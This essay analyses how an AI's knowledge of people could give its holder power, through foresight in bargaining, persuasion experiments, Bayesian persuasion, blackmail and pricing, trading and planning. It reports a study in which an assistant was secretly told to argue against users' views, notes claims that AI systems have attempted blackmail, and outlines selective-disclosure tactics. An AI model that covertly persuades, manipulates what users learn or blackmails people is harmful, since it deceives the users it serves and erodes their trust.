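Suppose the employer's AI can always foresee what the union will do, and the union knows this. If the union is going to give way, the employer will hold out and get 4. If the union is going to hold out, the employer will give way, because it gets 2 by giving way and only 1 by holding out. The union can work this out, so it knows it will get 2 if it gives way and 4 if it holds out. It therefore holds out, and the employer has to give way.

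Without the AI, neither side would know what the other was going to do. If the numbers measure real gains, the balanced strategy is for both sides to choose at random with equal odds, which gives each an average of 2.5. Foresight therefore lowers the employer's result from 2.5 to 2 and raises the union's from 2.5 to 4. The formula for the value of perfect information could never show a loss from knowing more, because it assumes that learning something doesn't change what anyone else does.

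The paradox depends on three conditions. The union must know about the employer's foresight and believe in it, so an employer that keeps its AI secret avoids the paradox. The union must also be able to stick to its decision once the employer has foreseen it. Finally, both sides must fear the same disaster. This last condition fails for a tax inspector who can foresee where a smuggler will land. The inspector gains from this foresight even if the smuggler knows about it, because the inspector loses nothing by being there.

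The employer could also commit itself first, for example by signing a contract that would bankrupt it if it raised wages. The union would then do better to give way, and the employer would get 4 because of the contract, not because of its AI. If the union had already made a similar commitment, signing would leave both with 1, and the AI could at most warn the employer not to sign.

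## Using knowledge of a person to influence them

A holder of this knowledge may be able to change a person's decision even without being able to predict it. It can tailor its arguments to the person, choose which facts reach them, or threaten to reveal something they want to hide. Experiments so far suggest that persuasion depends surprisingly little on knowing the person, whereas such threats are impossible without that knowledge.

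### Persuasion fitted to the person

An early experiment suggested that a few personal details make an AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

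Isolating the effect of the facts, though, requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article called that difference statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, so personal data may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

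A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect. In it, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Some models were given the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some methods also used nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

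Other changes mattered more. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

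Smaller studies also found little evidence that tailoring is powerful. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a holder whose profiles contain errors could do worse by tailoring to them.

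Tailoring may add little because people respond to arguments in similar ways. Suppose argument A moves half the population by 9 points and the other half by 8, and argument B does the reverse. A model that knows nothing about anyone moves people by 8.5 points on average with either argument. Picking the better argument for each person raises that to 9, so perfect knowledge adds half a point. People also reveal their objections as they talk. Conversations in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and part of that gain may have come from answering what each person had just said.

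However, none of these models knew much about the people they were talking to. Six or even a dozen facts about a person are far less than an AI could learn from years of their private messages.

### Better than human experts, but not for long

Even without a profile of the person it is talking to, AI can persuade better than people who do it professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

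The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write, and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its replies. The limits cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a holder of such an AI who doesn't care about the truth may lose little persuasive power by having it make things up.

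Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

A holder may not need a lasting effect if it wants people to act immediately. The AI also competed against professional fundraisers for Save the Children, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a fundraiser, though neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage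 points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, so a holder that wants signatures may need a different approach from the one that best changes attitudes.

### An assistant with a hidden agenda

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an issue with an AI. Outside a study, people mostly ask an assistant about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the assistant has to wait for a chance to persuade them.

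The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a summary of the information it had about them. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the assistant without this instruction for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

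Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The open conversation shifted support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by about 1, which could easily be chance.

One reason is that the assistant seldom had the opportunity. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 for people who did receive the arguments, and those whose habits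 gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded.

Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media with an assistant that favoured it without saying so. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A holder is therefore most likely to persuade users on subjects they raise themselves, but they seldom raise politics. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

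Users of the assistant with the hidden agenda rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Such suspicion may also make an assistant less persuasive, judging by the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to offer little protection. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, messages labeled as AI-written persuaded about as well as those labeled as human-written. A company that pushes its users too hard risks losing them to a competitor, but a government that allows only one assistant faces less of that risk.

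### Choosing what people learn

A holder can also influence people without arguing, by deciding what they find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this can work even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader wants.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed the truth about every defendant, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor, however, wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report whatever they find. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. With 100 defendants, the results are:

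| The investigation points to | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and he has told her no lies. If *p* is the share of defendants who are guilty and *t* is the probability of guilt at which the judge convicts, the largest share the prosecutor can get convicted, when *p* is below *t*, is

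p / t = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The investigation does not help the judge. She would have been right about 70 defendants if she had acquitted everyone. She is also right about 70 when she follows the evidence, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones.

The prosecutor does have to know the judge. Suppose half of all judges convict when guilt is at least 50% likely, and the other half only when it is at least 60% likely. An investigation designed for the lenient judges gets no convictions from the strict ones. One designed for the strict judges works on both, but produces convictions in only 0.3/0.6, or 50%, of cases. A prosecutor who can't tell the judges apart does best to use the second design. Being able to tell them apart raises the average conviction rate by five percentage points, to 55%, because the lenient judges then convict in 60% of cases and the strict ones still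 convict in 50%. But a prosecutor who mistakes a strict judge for a lenient one gets no convictions from that judge.

An AI assistant could do something similar for a company that sells pensions. It could choose which comparisons to run for each customer, report every result truthfully, and still get many people to switch to a pension that is worse for them.

The scheme can fail if the judge has a second source with different interests. Suppose a defence lawyer can order one more test on the 60 people whom the investigation points to. If the test proves just one of them guilty, 29 of the other 59 (49%) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59. If the prosecutor expects the defence to respond like this, he can do no better than reveal the whole truth and get the 30 guilty people convicted.

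Competition helps the decision-maker in most of the more general models. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that more competition tends to bring out more information. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the decision-maker can consult only one source but chooses which. She still keeps all the benefit of the information, provided the sources are at least slightly unsure of one another's aims. In laboratory experiments, Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, also found that two competing sources together revealed more than a lone source, which people followed much as the original model predicts.

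This protection depends on people consulting a rival source. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out that an assistant merges its sources into one account and settles their disagreements, so omissions are harder for users to notice than in a page of search results. Someone who doesn't suspect any selection is also easier to mislead than the judge, who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. If she wrongly believed that his tests were always accurate, he could get everyone convicted by using tests that always point to guilt, at least until she noticed that no one was ever found innocent and began to doubt the tests.

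### Could an assistant reshape most people's opinions?

In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted a much larger effect than any of these experiments has found. He wrote that much more powerful models that knew people's daily lives and influenced them over months or years could probably end up "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He worried mainly about governments using such models to secure loyalty, but warned that AI companies could also brainwash their users.

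The evidence supports part of this. AI can change opinions in a single conversation, outperform expert persuaders and get people to act. Amodei also cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs of how strongly even current models can influence people. These cases suggest that some people are very susceptible, but not that most are, or that whoever holds the AI could steer them towards a chosen ideology.

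There is much less evidence that AI is so persuasive because it knows people well. In experiments so far, personal data has added little. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was changed mainly because they kept using it, not because it remembered them or had their profile. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they shared. Familiarity may therefore matter more than knowledge, but five days is too short to show much about what happens over years.

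How far hidden persuasion could move opinions depends largely on whether its small effects accumulate. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, opinions would move by about 0.22 in a year and 1.1 in five years, a very large change. If instead the effect faded at a steady rate that left 15% after ten months, as in the experiment with expert persuaders, it would lose about 30% every eight weeks, and the total would level off at around 0.11, less than a third of the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues saw no clear increase from week to week, which fits the second calculation better, though their study was too short to settle the question.

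Nobody has tested the situation Amodei describes. No experiment has lasted for years, used a person's full history of messages, or trained a model to persuade people secretly over a long period. The assistant in the eight-week study was instructed to be restrained, and its users were free to read and hear whatever else they liked. A government could take away that freedom by blocking rival assistants and news sources, and the prosecutor example suggests that this might matter more than a better profile. More capable models may also find methods that don't rely on volume. But the evidence so far suggests that a holder could realistically tip a close vote or prompt a particular action, not that it could give most people any ideology it chose.

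### Leverage from secrets

A threat works differently, because the holder doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Suppose an official has hidden a bribe and would lose *L* if it came out. Let *r* be the chance of exposure if the official refuses a demand and *s* the chance of exposure if the official complies. Complying is worthwhile only if it costs less than

(r − s) · L

If *L* is 100, *r* is 60% and *s* is 10%, the official will give up anything worth less than 50. If the official thinks the threat is a bluff and puts *r* at 20%, the most the blackmailer can get is 10. The blackmailer therefore has to make the threat credible and be able to keep the secret. If the bribe will come out anyway, *r* and *s* are equal and the official gains nothing by complying.

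These two requirements conflict. Exposing one victim makes the next threat more believable, but the blackmailer can't use that secret again and may be identified. Victims who comply can't be sure that the blackmailer hasn't kept a copy and won't demand more. Some victims will prefer to confess, which ends the threat.

J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, found a way to reduce these risks. William Sullivan, once the Bureau's head of domestic intelligence, later said that an agent would tell a senator the Bureau had happened to come across something embarrassing about his family and thought he would want to know. The senator then knew what the Bureau had, but because the agent had demanded nothing, he had no threat to report.

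Hoover's most sensitive files covered few people. Attorney General Edward Levi told Congress in 1975 that 164 files from Hoover's office had survived and 48 of them concerned public figures, including 17 members of Congress. The full number is unknown because Hoover's secretary destroyed his personal files after he died.

It is also hard to say how much power the files gave Hoover. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement, and Richard Nixon considered removing him in 1971 but held back, partly because he feared what Hoover might do in return. But Hoover was also popular, and useful to presidents, who asked him for information about their opponents. The files probably helped protect his job and discourage scrutiny of the Bureau, but they didn't let him dictate what the government did.

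J. Edgar Hoover's best-documented attempt at coercion failed. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from hidden microphones in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that King understood as urging him to kill himself. King carried on with his campaign. FBI officials also offered material about his private life to journalists, who didn't publish it. Exposure harms a victim only if someone is willing to spread the secret and the public cares about it.

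Hoover needed agents, informants and microphones to find secrets. An AI that could read a whole country's messages might find something damaging about most adults, including things they had never stated outright. It could also write the threats, and Amodei lists blackmail among the behaviours AI systems have already shown. Publishing a secret no longer takes a willing newspaper. But victims can now claim that a genuine recording is an AI fake, and a secret may do less damage if everybody else's are coming out too.

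Blackmailing a whole population would also be hard to keep secret. If each victim independently has a 1% chance of going public, the chance that at least one of 500 does so is over 99%. With 12 victims, it is about 11%. Secrets are therefore most useful against a few people, such as the judges, ministers or generals whose decisions a ruler most needs to control and finds hardest to predict.

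## Turning knowledge into economic power

Whoever holds this knowledge can make money from it through voluntary deals as well as through blackmail, which makes an enemy of every victim. A seller can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, and a trader can buy whatever others have priced too low. A government could go further and use the knowledge to run the economy.

### A price for every buyer

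Suppose a seller has no costs and no rivals, and the most that people would pay for its product is spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of *p*, its average profit per person is

p · (1 − p/100)

The best single price for the seller is 50. Half the people buy, and the seller makes an average of 25 per person, counting those who don't buy. The buyers' gain, meaning what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, averages 12.5 per person on the same basis. A seller that knew the most each person would pay would charge exactly that. Everyone would buy, the seller would make an average of 50 per person, and the buyers would gain nothing.

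Partial knowledge can leave both the seller and the buyers better off than a single price would. If the seller learns only whether each person is in the upper or lower half, it will charge the upper half 50 and the lower half 25, and some people who used to go without can now afford the product. But buyers do worse as the seller's knowledge becomes more detailed.

| What the seller knows about each person | Seller's profit per person | Buyers' gain per person |
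|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 |
| Which half they are in | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| Which quarter | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Which tenth | 45.3 | 4.6 |
| Their exact limit | 50 | 0 |

Information can also divide buyers into less tidy groups than these. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proved that the right grouping can produce any split of the gains from trade that meets three conditions: buyers don't lose by trading, the seller earns at least as much as with its best single price, and the two together get no more than the trade is worth. In this market, the buyers' gain could therefore be anything from 0 to 25.

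Giving a seller some information about buyers can help the buyers. Suppose that 60 people would pay 100 for a product and 40 would pay only 50. The seller does best to charge 100 and earn 6,000, so the 40 go without. Now a shopping assistant puts those 40 in a group with 40 of the people who would pay 100, and tells the seller only which group each person belongs to. In the mixed group, the seller earns 4,000 whether it charges 50 or 100, so it may as well charge 50. It still charges the other 20 people 100 and still earns 6,000 in total. But everyone now gets the product, and 40 of the people who would have paid 100 save 50 each. If the assistant had told the seller everyone's limit, the seller would have earned 8,000 and the buyers would have gained nothing. The assistant knows the same facts in both cases, so who benefits depends on whether it acts for the buyers or the seller.

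### An experiment with real prices

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) tested personalised prices at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that charged employers $99 a month. In September 2015, the company quoted random prices to nearly 8,000 new customers. The researchers used the results to estimate how each customer's response to price depended on the details they gave when registering, such as their state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer. They then predicted how much different pricing policies would earn.

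| Policy | Monthly price | Predicted revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| The old price | $99 | $25.09 |
| The best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |
| Personalised, no cap | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |

Most of the improvement came from finding a better single price, which required knowing only how customers as a whole respond. Personalising the price added another 19%, but it would have cut customers' total gain by 25%, even though 63% of them would have paid less than $327. The minority willing to pay the most, who tended to be larger firms, would have lost out.

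The company's managers wouldn't charge more than $499, partly because they feared resentment. Dubé and Misra tested the policy with that cap on new customers two months later. Personalised prices brought in $41.59 per potential customer, compared with $37.79 for a single price of $249. The 10% gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

Even without the cap, personalised prices would have earned only 30% of what the company could have made by knowing the most each customer would pay. That is about 0.07 on the weather forecasters' scale, where an oracle scores 1. An AI that had read a customer's emails about its budget would surely do better than a model that had seen a registration form. Dubé and Misra doubt that any firm could learn every customer's exact limit, because even customers with long purchase histories switch brands unpredictably.

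Nobody knows how common personalised pricing is, since each buyer normally sees only one price. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from documents it had demanded from companies that supply pricing tools. The companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops, and their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. But the Commission's examples were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how shops use them.

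In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two partner groups published an investigation in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price at the same time in the same shop, with the highest up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that these were random tests that used no personal data, and it soon ended them. But ZipRecruiter's personalised prices also began with random tests. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't generally forbid the practice.

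Competition can protect buyers more than disclosure does. Suppose a traveller would pay 90 for a flight that costs an airline 40 to provide. An airline that knows this and has no rival can charge 90. If two airlines know it, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 40, and the knowledge earns them almost nothing. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, makes a similar point, citing theoretical work by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers: rivals who can identify a firm's customers can tempt them away with discounts. CCIA has an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound where buyers can go elsewhere. The only hospital in a district, or the only employer in a town, can take most of the gain from a deal if it knows the other side's limit.

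### What a trader can earn from knowing more

A holder seems able to gain much more in a financial market, because it can trade with the whole world there without having any customers. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gave the standard account of how much private knowledge is worth in such a market. Its model has three kinds of traders. A single informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Others buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers, the dealers who set the price, see only the total of everyone's orders and can't tell who placed them.

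If more people want to buy than sell, the dealers suspect that someone knows something, so they raise the price. The informed trader therefore pays more for each share the more it buys. Let σᵥ be the standard deviation of the share's value, given what the public knows, and let σᵤ be the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net orders. When the informed trader places its best order and the dealers set the price they should expect to be fair, its expected profit is

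½ · σᵥ · σᵤ

If σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 100,000 shares, the expected profit is $100,000. Suppose the trader learns that the share is worth $3 more than its price. The trader's best order is 150,000 shares, which raises the price by $1.50 on average and leaves a profit of $1.50 per share, or $225,000. An order of 300,000 shares would raise the price by the full $3 on average, leaving no profit.

Trading also reveals what the trader knows. One round of trading halves the public's uncertainty, measured as variance. If the trader can spread its orders over many small rounds, it can double its expected profit to $200,000, but by the end the price reflects everything the trader knew.

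The dealers break even on average, so the informed trader's profit comes entirely from the uninformed traders. If they stopped trading, σᵤ would be zero, and the informed trader would earn nothing even if he knew the share's exact value. He can't earn more in a market than other people are willing to lose there. They will accept some losses because they need to trade, for example to pay for a house or to insure against a bad harvest, but they have less reason to stay if one trader always wins.

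Rivals shrink the profit much faster. If *N* traders all know the share's value and compete, a standard extension of the model puts their combined expected profit at

σᵥ · σᵤ · √N / (N + 1)

Ten such traders would make about $57,500 between them, or $5,750 each, while a lone trader would make $100,000. A holder therefore earns less from trading when more traders share its knowledge. The formula also has no term for the trader's wealth, so once a holder has enough money to place its best order, more money doesn't raise its profit.

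### AI on prediction markets

The best reports of AI trading profits are consistent with this. One start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American market for bets on future events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rose.

Both stories are plausible, given how well the best AI systems now forecast. A bot from Preseen also beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so two successes are weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns.

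According to Astral Codex Ten, such profits may come as much from speed and diligence as from better judgement. A skilled person might spend hours finding a mispriced bet and working out the odds, then be able to stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets every week.

The Kalshi founder said he couldn't repeat the feat. Multiplying his money by the same factor again would have brought him over $100 billion, but his AI had already taken the easy money and others with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Someone with such an AI could earn much more in the stock market, which has far more uninformed money, but there too the easy profits would run out and competition would grow. Trading also suits an AI that acts for its own ends, because trading requires little more than an account and a small stake.

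### Hayek's case against the planner

Sellers and traders use knowledge within a market, while a central planner would use it to replace the market. Economists argued for decades about whether that was possible. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan efficiently. He argued that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no real prices and planners could not compare the costs of different projects. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

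Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a planning board could not have the information it would need. Much of what matters in an economy is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is leaving half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. It can't be passed to the planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location, and those differences may be important to a particular decision.

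Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers all over the world use less tin and switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those too, though hardly any of the manufacturers know about the mine. Hayek compared the system to a set of dials from which an engineer can read all he needs to know. A price leaves out nearly everything about the situation behind it, which is why the Knight First Amendment Institute essay groups markets with bureaucracies and AI models as systems that simplify society in order to manage it. A planner could therefore do better than a market if it knew more of what matters than prices convey, even if it didn't know everything.

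### Does AI weaken the argument?

*AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, reports that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has asked whether AI undermines the strongest argument against a planned economy. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) had already dismissed "digital socialism" as a chimera.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case that AI does weaken the argument, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They think advanced AI will make local knowledge easier to record and send to the centre, and will let the centre use far more of it. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn that from its tills. An AI can also keep a separate record of every item, so it doesn't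 have to lump unlike things together as Hayek's statisticians did.

Their model compares a headquarters with local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. Managers put more effort into learning local tastes if they own their branch, because they could still profit from that effort if they fell out with the chain. If headquarters owns the branches, it can coordinate them. Let λ be how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters coordinates the branches, α the share of that effort's ordinary yield that a manager could get alone, *N* the number of branches, and *K* the number that headquarters can keep track of. Central ownership is sure to be more productive if

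λ > (N / K) · (1 + α · (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 branches and α is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only 10 of them, coordination would have to make effort about 12 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If an AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. But if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is better in the model no matter how much coordination would help.

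Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of this shift in retailing long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales made by single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. This is good evidence that information technology can help large firms grow, but weaker evidence about planning a whole economy, because both firms bought flour, lorries and labour at market prices and lost customers if they planned badly.

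In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, Goldfarb argues that knowledge could just as well move outward from headquarters. In many chains, headquarters has the expertise that is hard to put into words, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the branches follow a manual. An AI that gave a café owner this expertise would make the chain less necessary. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly to individuals and small firms, as the internet did, which would prevent one holder from having the knowledge to itself. His reply casts doubt on whether such a holder will exist, more than on what it could do.

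### Calculating the plan

Planners long thought their main problem was computing power. Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". In 1962, Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the whole Soviet economy, and the CIA set up a task force to study the threat. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the network would have cost over a trillion dollars in today's money, and the Soviet authorities never built it.

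Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle. A basic plan has to satisfy

x = A·x + d

Here *x* lists how much of each product the economy makes, *d* lists how much of each product people want to consume, and *A* records how much of each product goes into making every other. With 10 million products and 100 ingredients for each, *A* has a billion nonzero entries. A computer can start with a guess for *x* and improve it by running through these entries repeatedly. Fifty passes would take about 50 billion multiplications, which an ordinary server can do in under a minute. Finding the best way to make each product is harder, but a planner only needs to find a good one.

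It is hard to fill in *A* and *d* and keep them correct. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise only because things change, and the plan has to change every time a supplier fails to deliver. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues AI is unlikely to predict accurately the outcomes of systems whose parts influence one another. He draws on Hayek's claim that in a sufficiently complex system this is an "actual impossibility". But a planner who can recalculate every hour doesn't have to predict next year's economy.

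### Getting honest answers

A planner also depends on people who may gain by misleading it. Suppose a ministry needs a machine part that half the factories can make for 10 and half for 20, and only each factory knows its own cost. If the ministry pays whatever cost each factory reports, they will all report 20, and the factories that can make it for 10 will keep the difference.

An AI with access to the suppliers' electricity use, payrolls and deliveries could work out their true costs. The ministry would then pay 15 on average instead of 20. This is personalised pricing with the AI's holder as the buyer instead of the seller, and it would also work for a dominant company.

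The saving may not last, because the factories lose their reason to improve. Suppose a factory that makes the part for 20 could get its cost down to 10 by a reorganisation that costs its manager 4 per part. A manager who can keep the 10 will do it. One who expects the AI to spot the saving and the ministry to take it won't. In time, every factory may have a cost of 20, even though the ministry knows all their costs perfectly. The ministry could promise to let factories keep what they save, but this works only if they believe the promise while it is watching their accounts. An AI could also reward the effort directly, if it could tell a manager looking for an improvement nobody has thought of from one wasting time.

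People may also hide what they have. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* warns that under central control consumers hoard or barter, businesses withdraw, and data become unreliable as people try to avoid the planner's control. The site campaigns for free markets, but its warning matches what happens when people game any known rule. Cameras and payment records would make hoarding harder, but they would be less useful against someone who does less work than they could.

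### Knowledge that only trading creates

Some economic knowledge doesn't exist until people act. In 1979, Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman over the objections of the rest of the company, whose surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what people wanted would have produced the Walkman, because its existence helped create the demand for it. Even an AI that had read every letter and diary in Japan before the launch might have found nobody who wanted one.

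The argument is strong against a planner that only collects data, but an AI could also run experiments. ZipRecruiter didn't know how many customers would pay $249 until it asked them to, and a planner could run the same kind of test in its own shops. The harder part is trying enough things that it expects to fail. Suppose 50 entrepreneurs each back a different odd idea with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. A planner that funded only the ideas it rated highly would turn down all 50. It could set money aside for long shots, but if it chose them all with the same model, it would tend to overlook the same things every time.

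The consequences of failure also differ. As the Cosmos Institute points out, an entrepreneur who is wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that abolishes its price system has made one bet that it can't easily undo.

A holder can avoid much of this objection by keeping markets. A government with a very knowledgeable AI could let prices guide most of the economy, use them as information alongside everything else it knew, and intervene through taxes, loans and contracts only where it knew better. Abolishing prices would destroy one of its best sources of information about the economy. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay made a similar point, that complete planning may be impossible but states could still do ten times as much planning as they do now, and do a lot of damage.

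### Large profits or control of the economy?

On its own, each of these gains has a limit. Knowing the most each buyer would pay doubled the seller's profit in the first example, but that knowledge would have earned the seller almost nothing if a rival had also had it. A trader's profit stops growing once the trader can place its best order. A holder that relied on knowledge alone would therefore become very rich but could not tell anyone else what to produce.

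However, a holder can use its profits to buy control of other firms, which makes its knowledge more valuable. If it bought out a rival airline, it could charge the traveller 90 again. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, see no natural limit to this process. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so those who produce it earn little from it, while those with the scale to gather and exploit it take a disproportionate share of its value. Every merger between such firms makes them stronger than they were apart, so the process could end in a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors hold financial, informational and market power.

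That argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and it holds only if the leader stays ahead. In the trading model, nine equally informed rivals cut a trader's profit by 94%. If other firms got a similar AI within a year or two, the leader would have to buy most of what mattered before its advantage disappeared. Meanwhile, owners would raise their prices, and governments could still block the sales.

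A private holder is most likely to get further if it owns something others can't do without. Acemoglu (2023) doubts that markets will keep knowledge dispersed when a few huge companies lead the development of AI, and finds it easy to imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model. If most people also shopped through that model, and most firms used it to set prices and choose suppliers, its owner would know both sides of nearly every deal and could decide what each learned about the other. The owner could favour either side, as the shopping assistant did, and a firm the model stopped recommending might lose most of its customers. The owner would come close to controlling an economy, but this power would come as much from its position between buyers and sellers as from what the AI knew.

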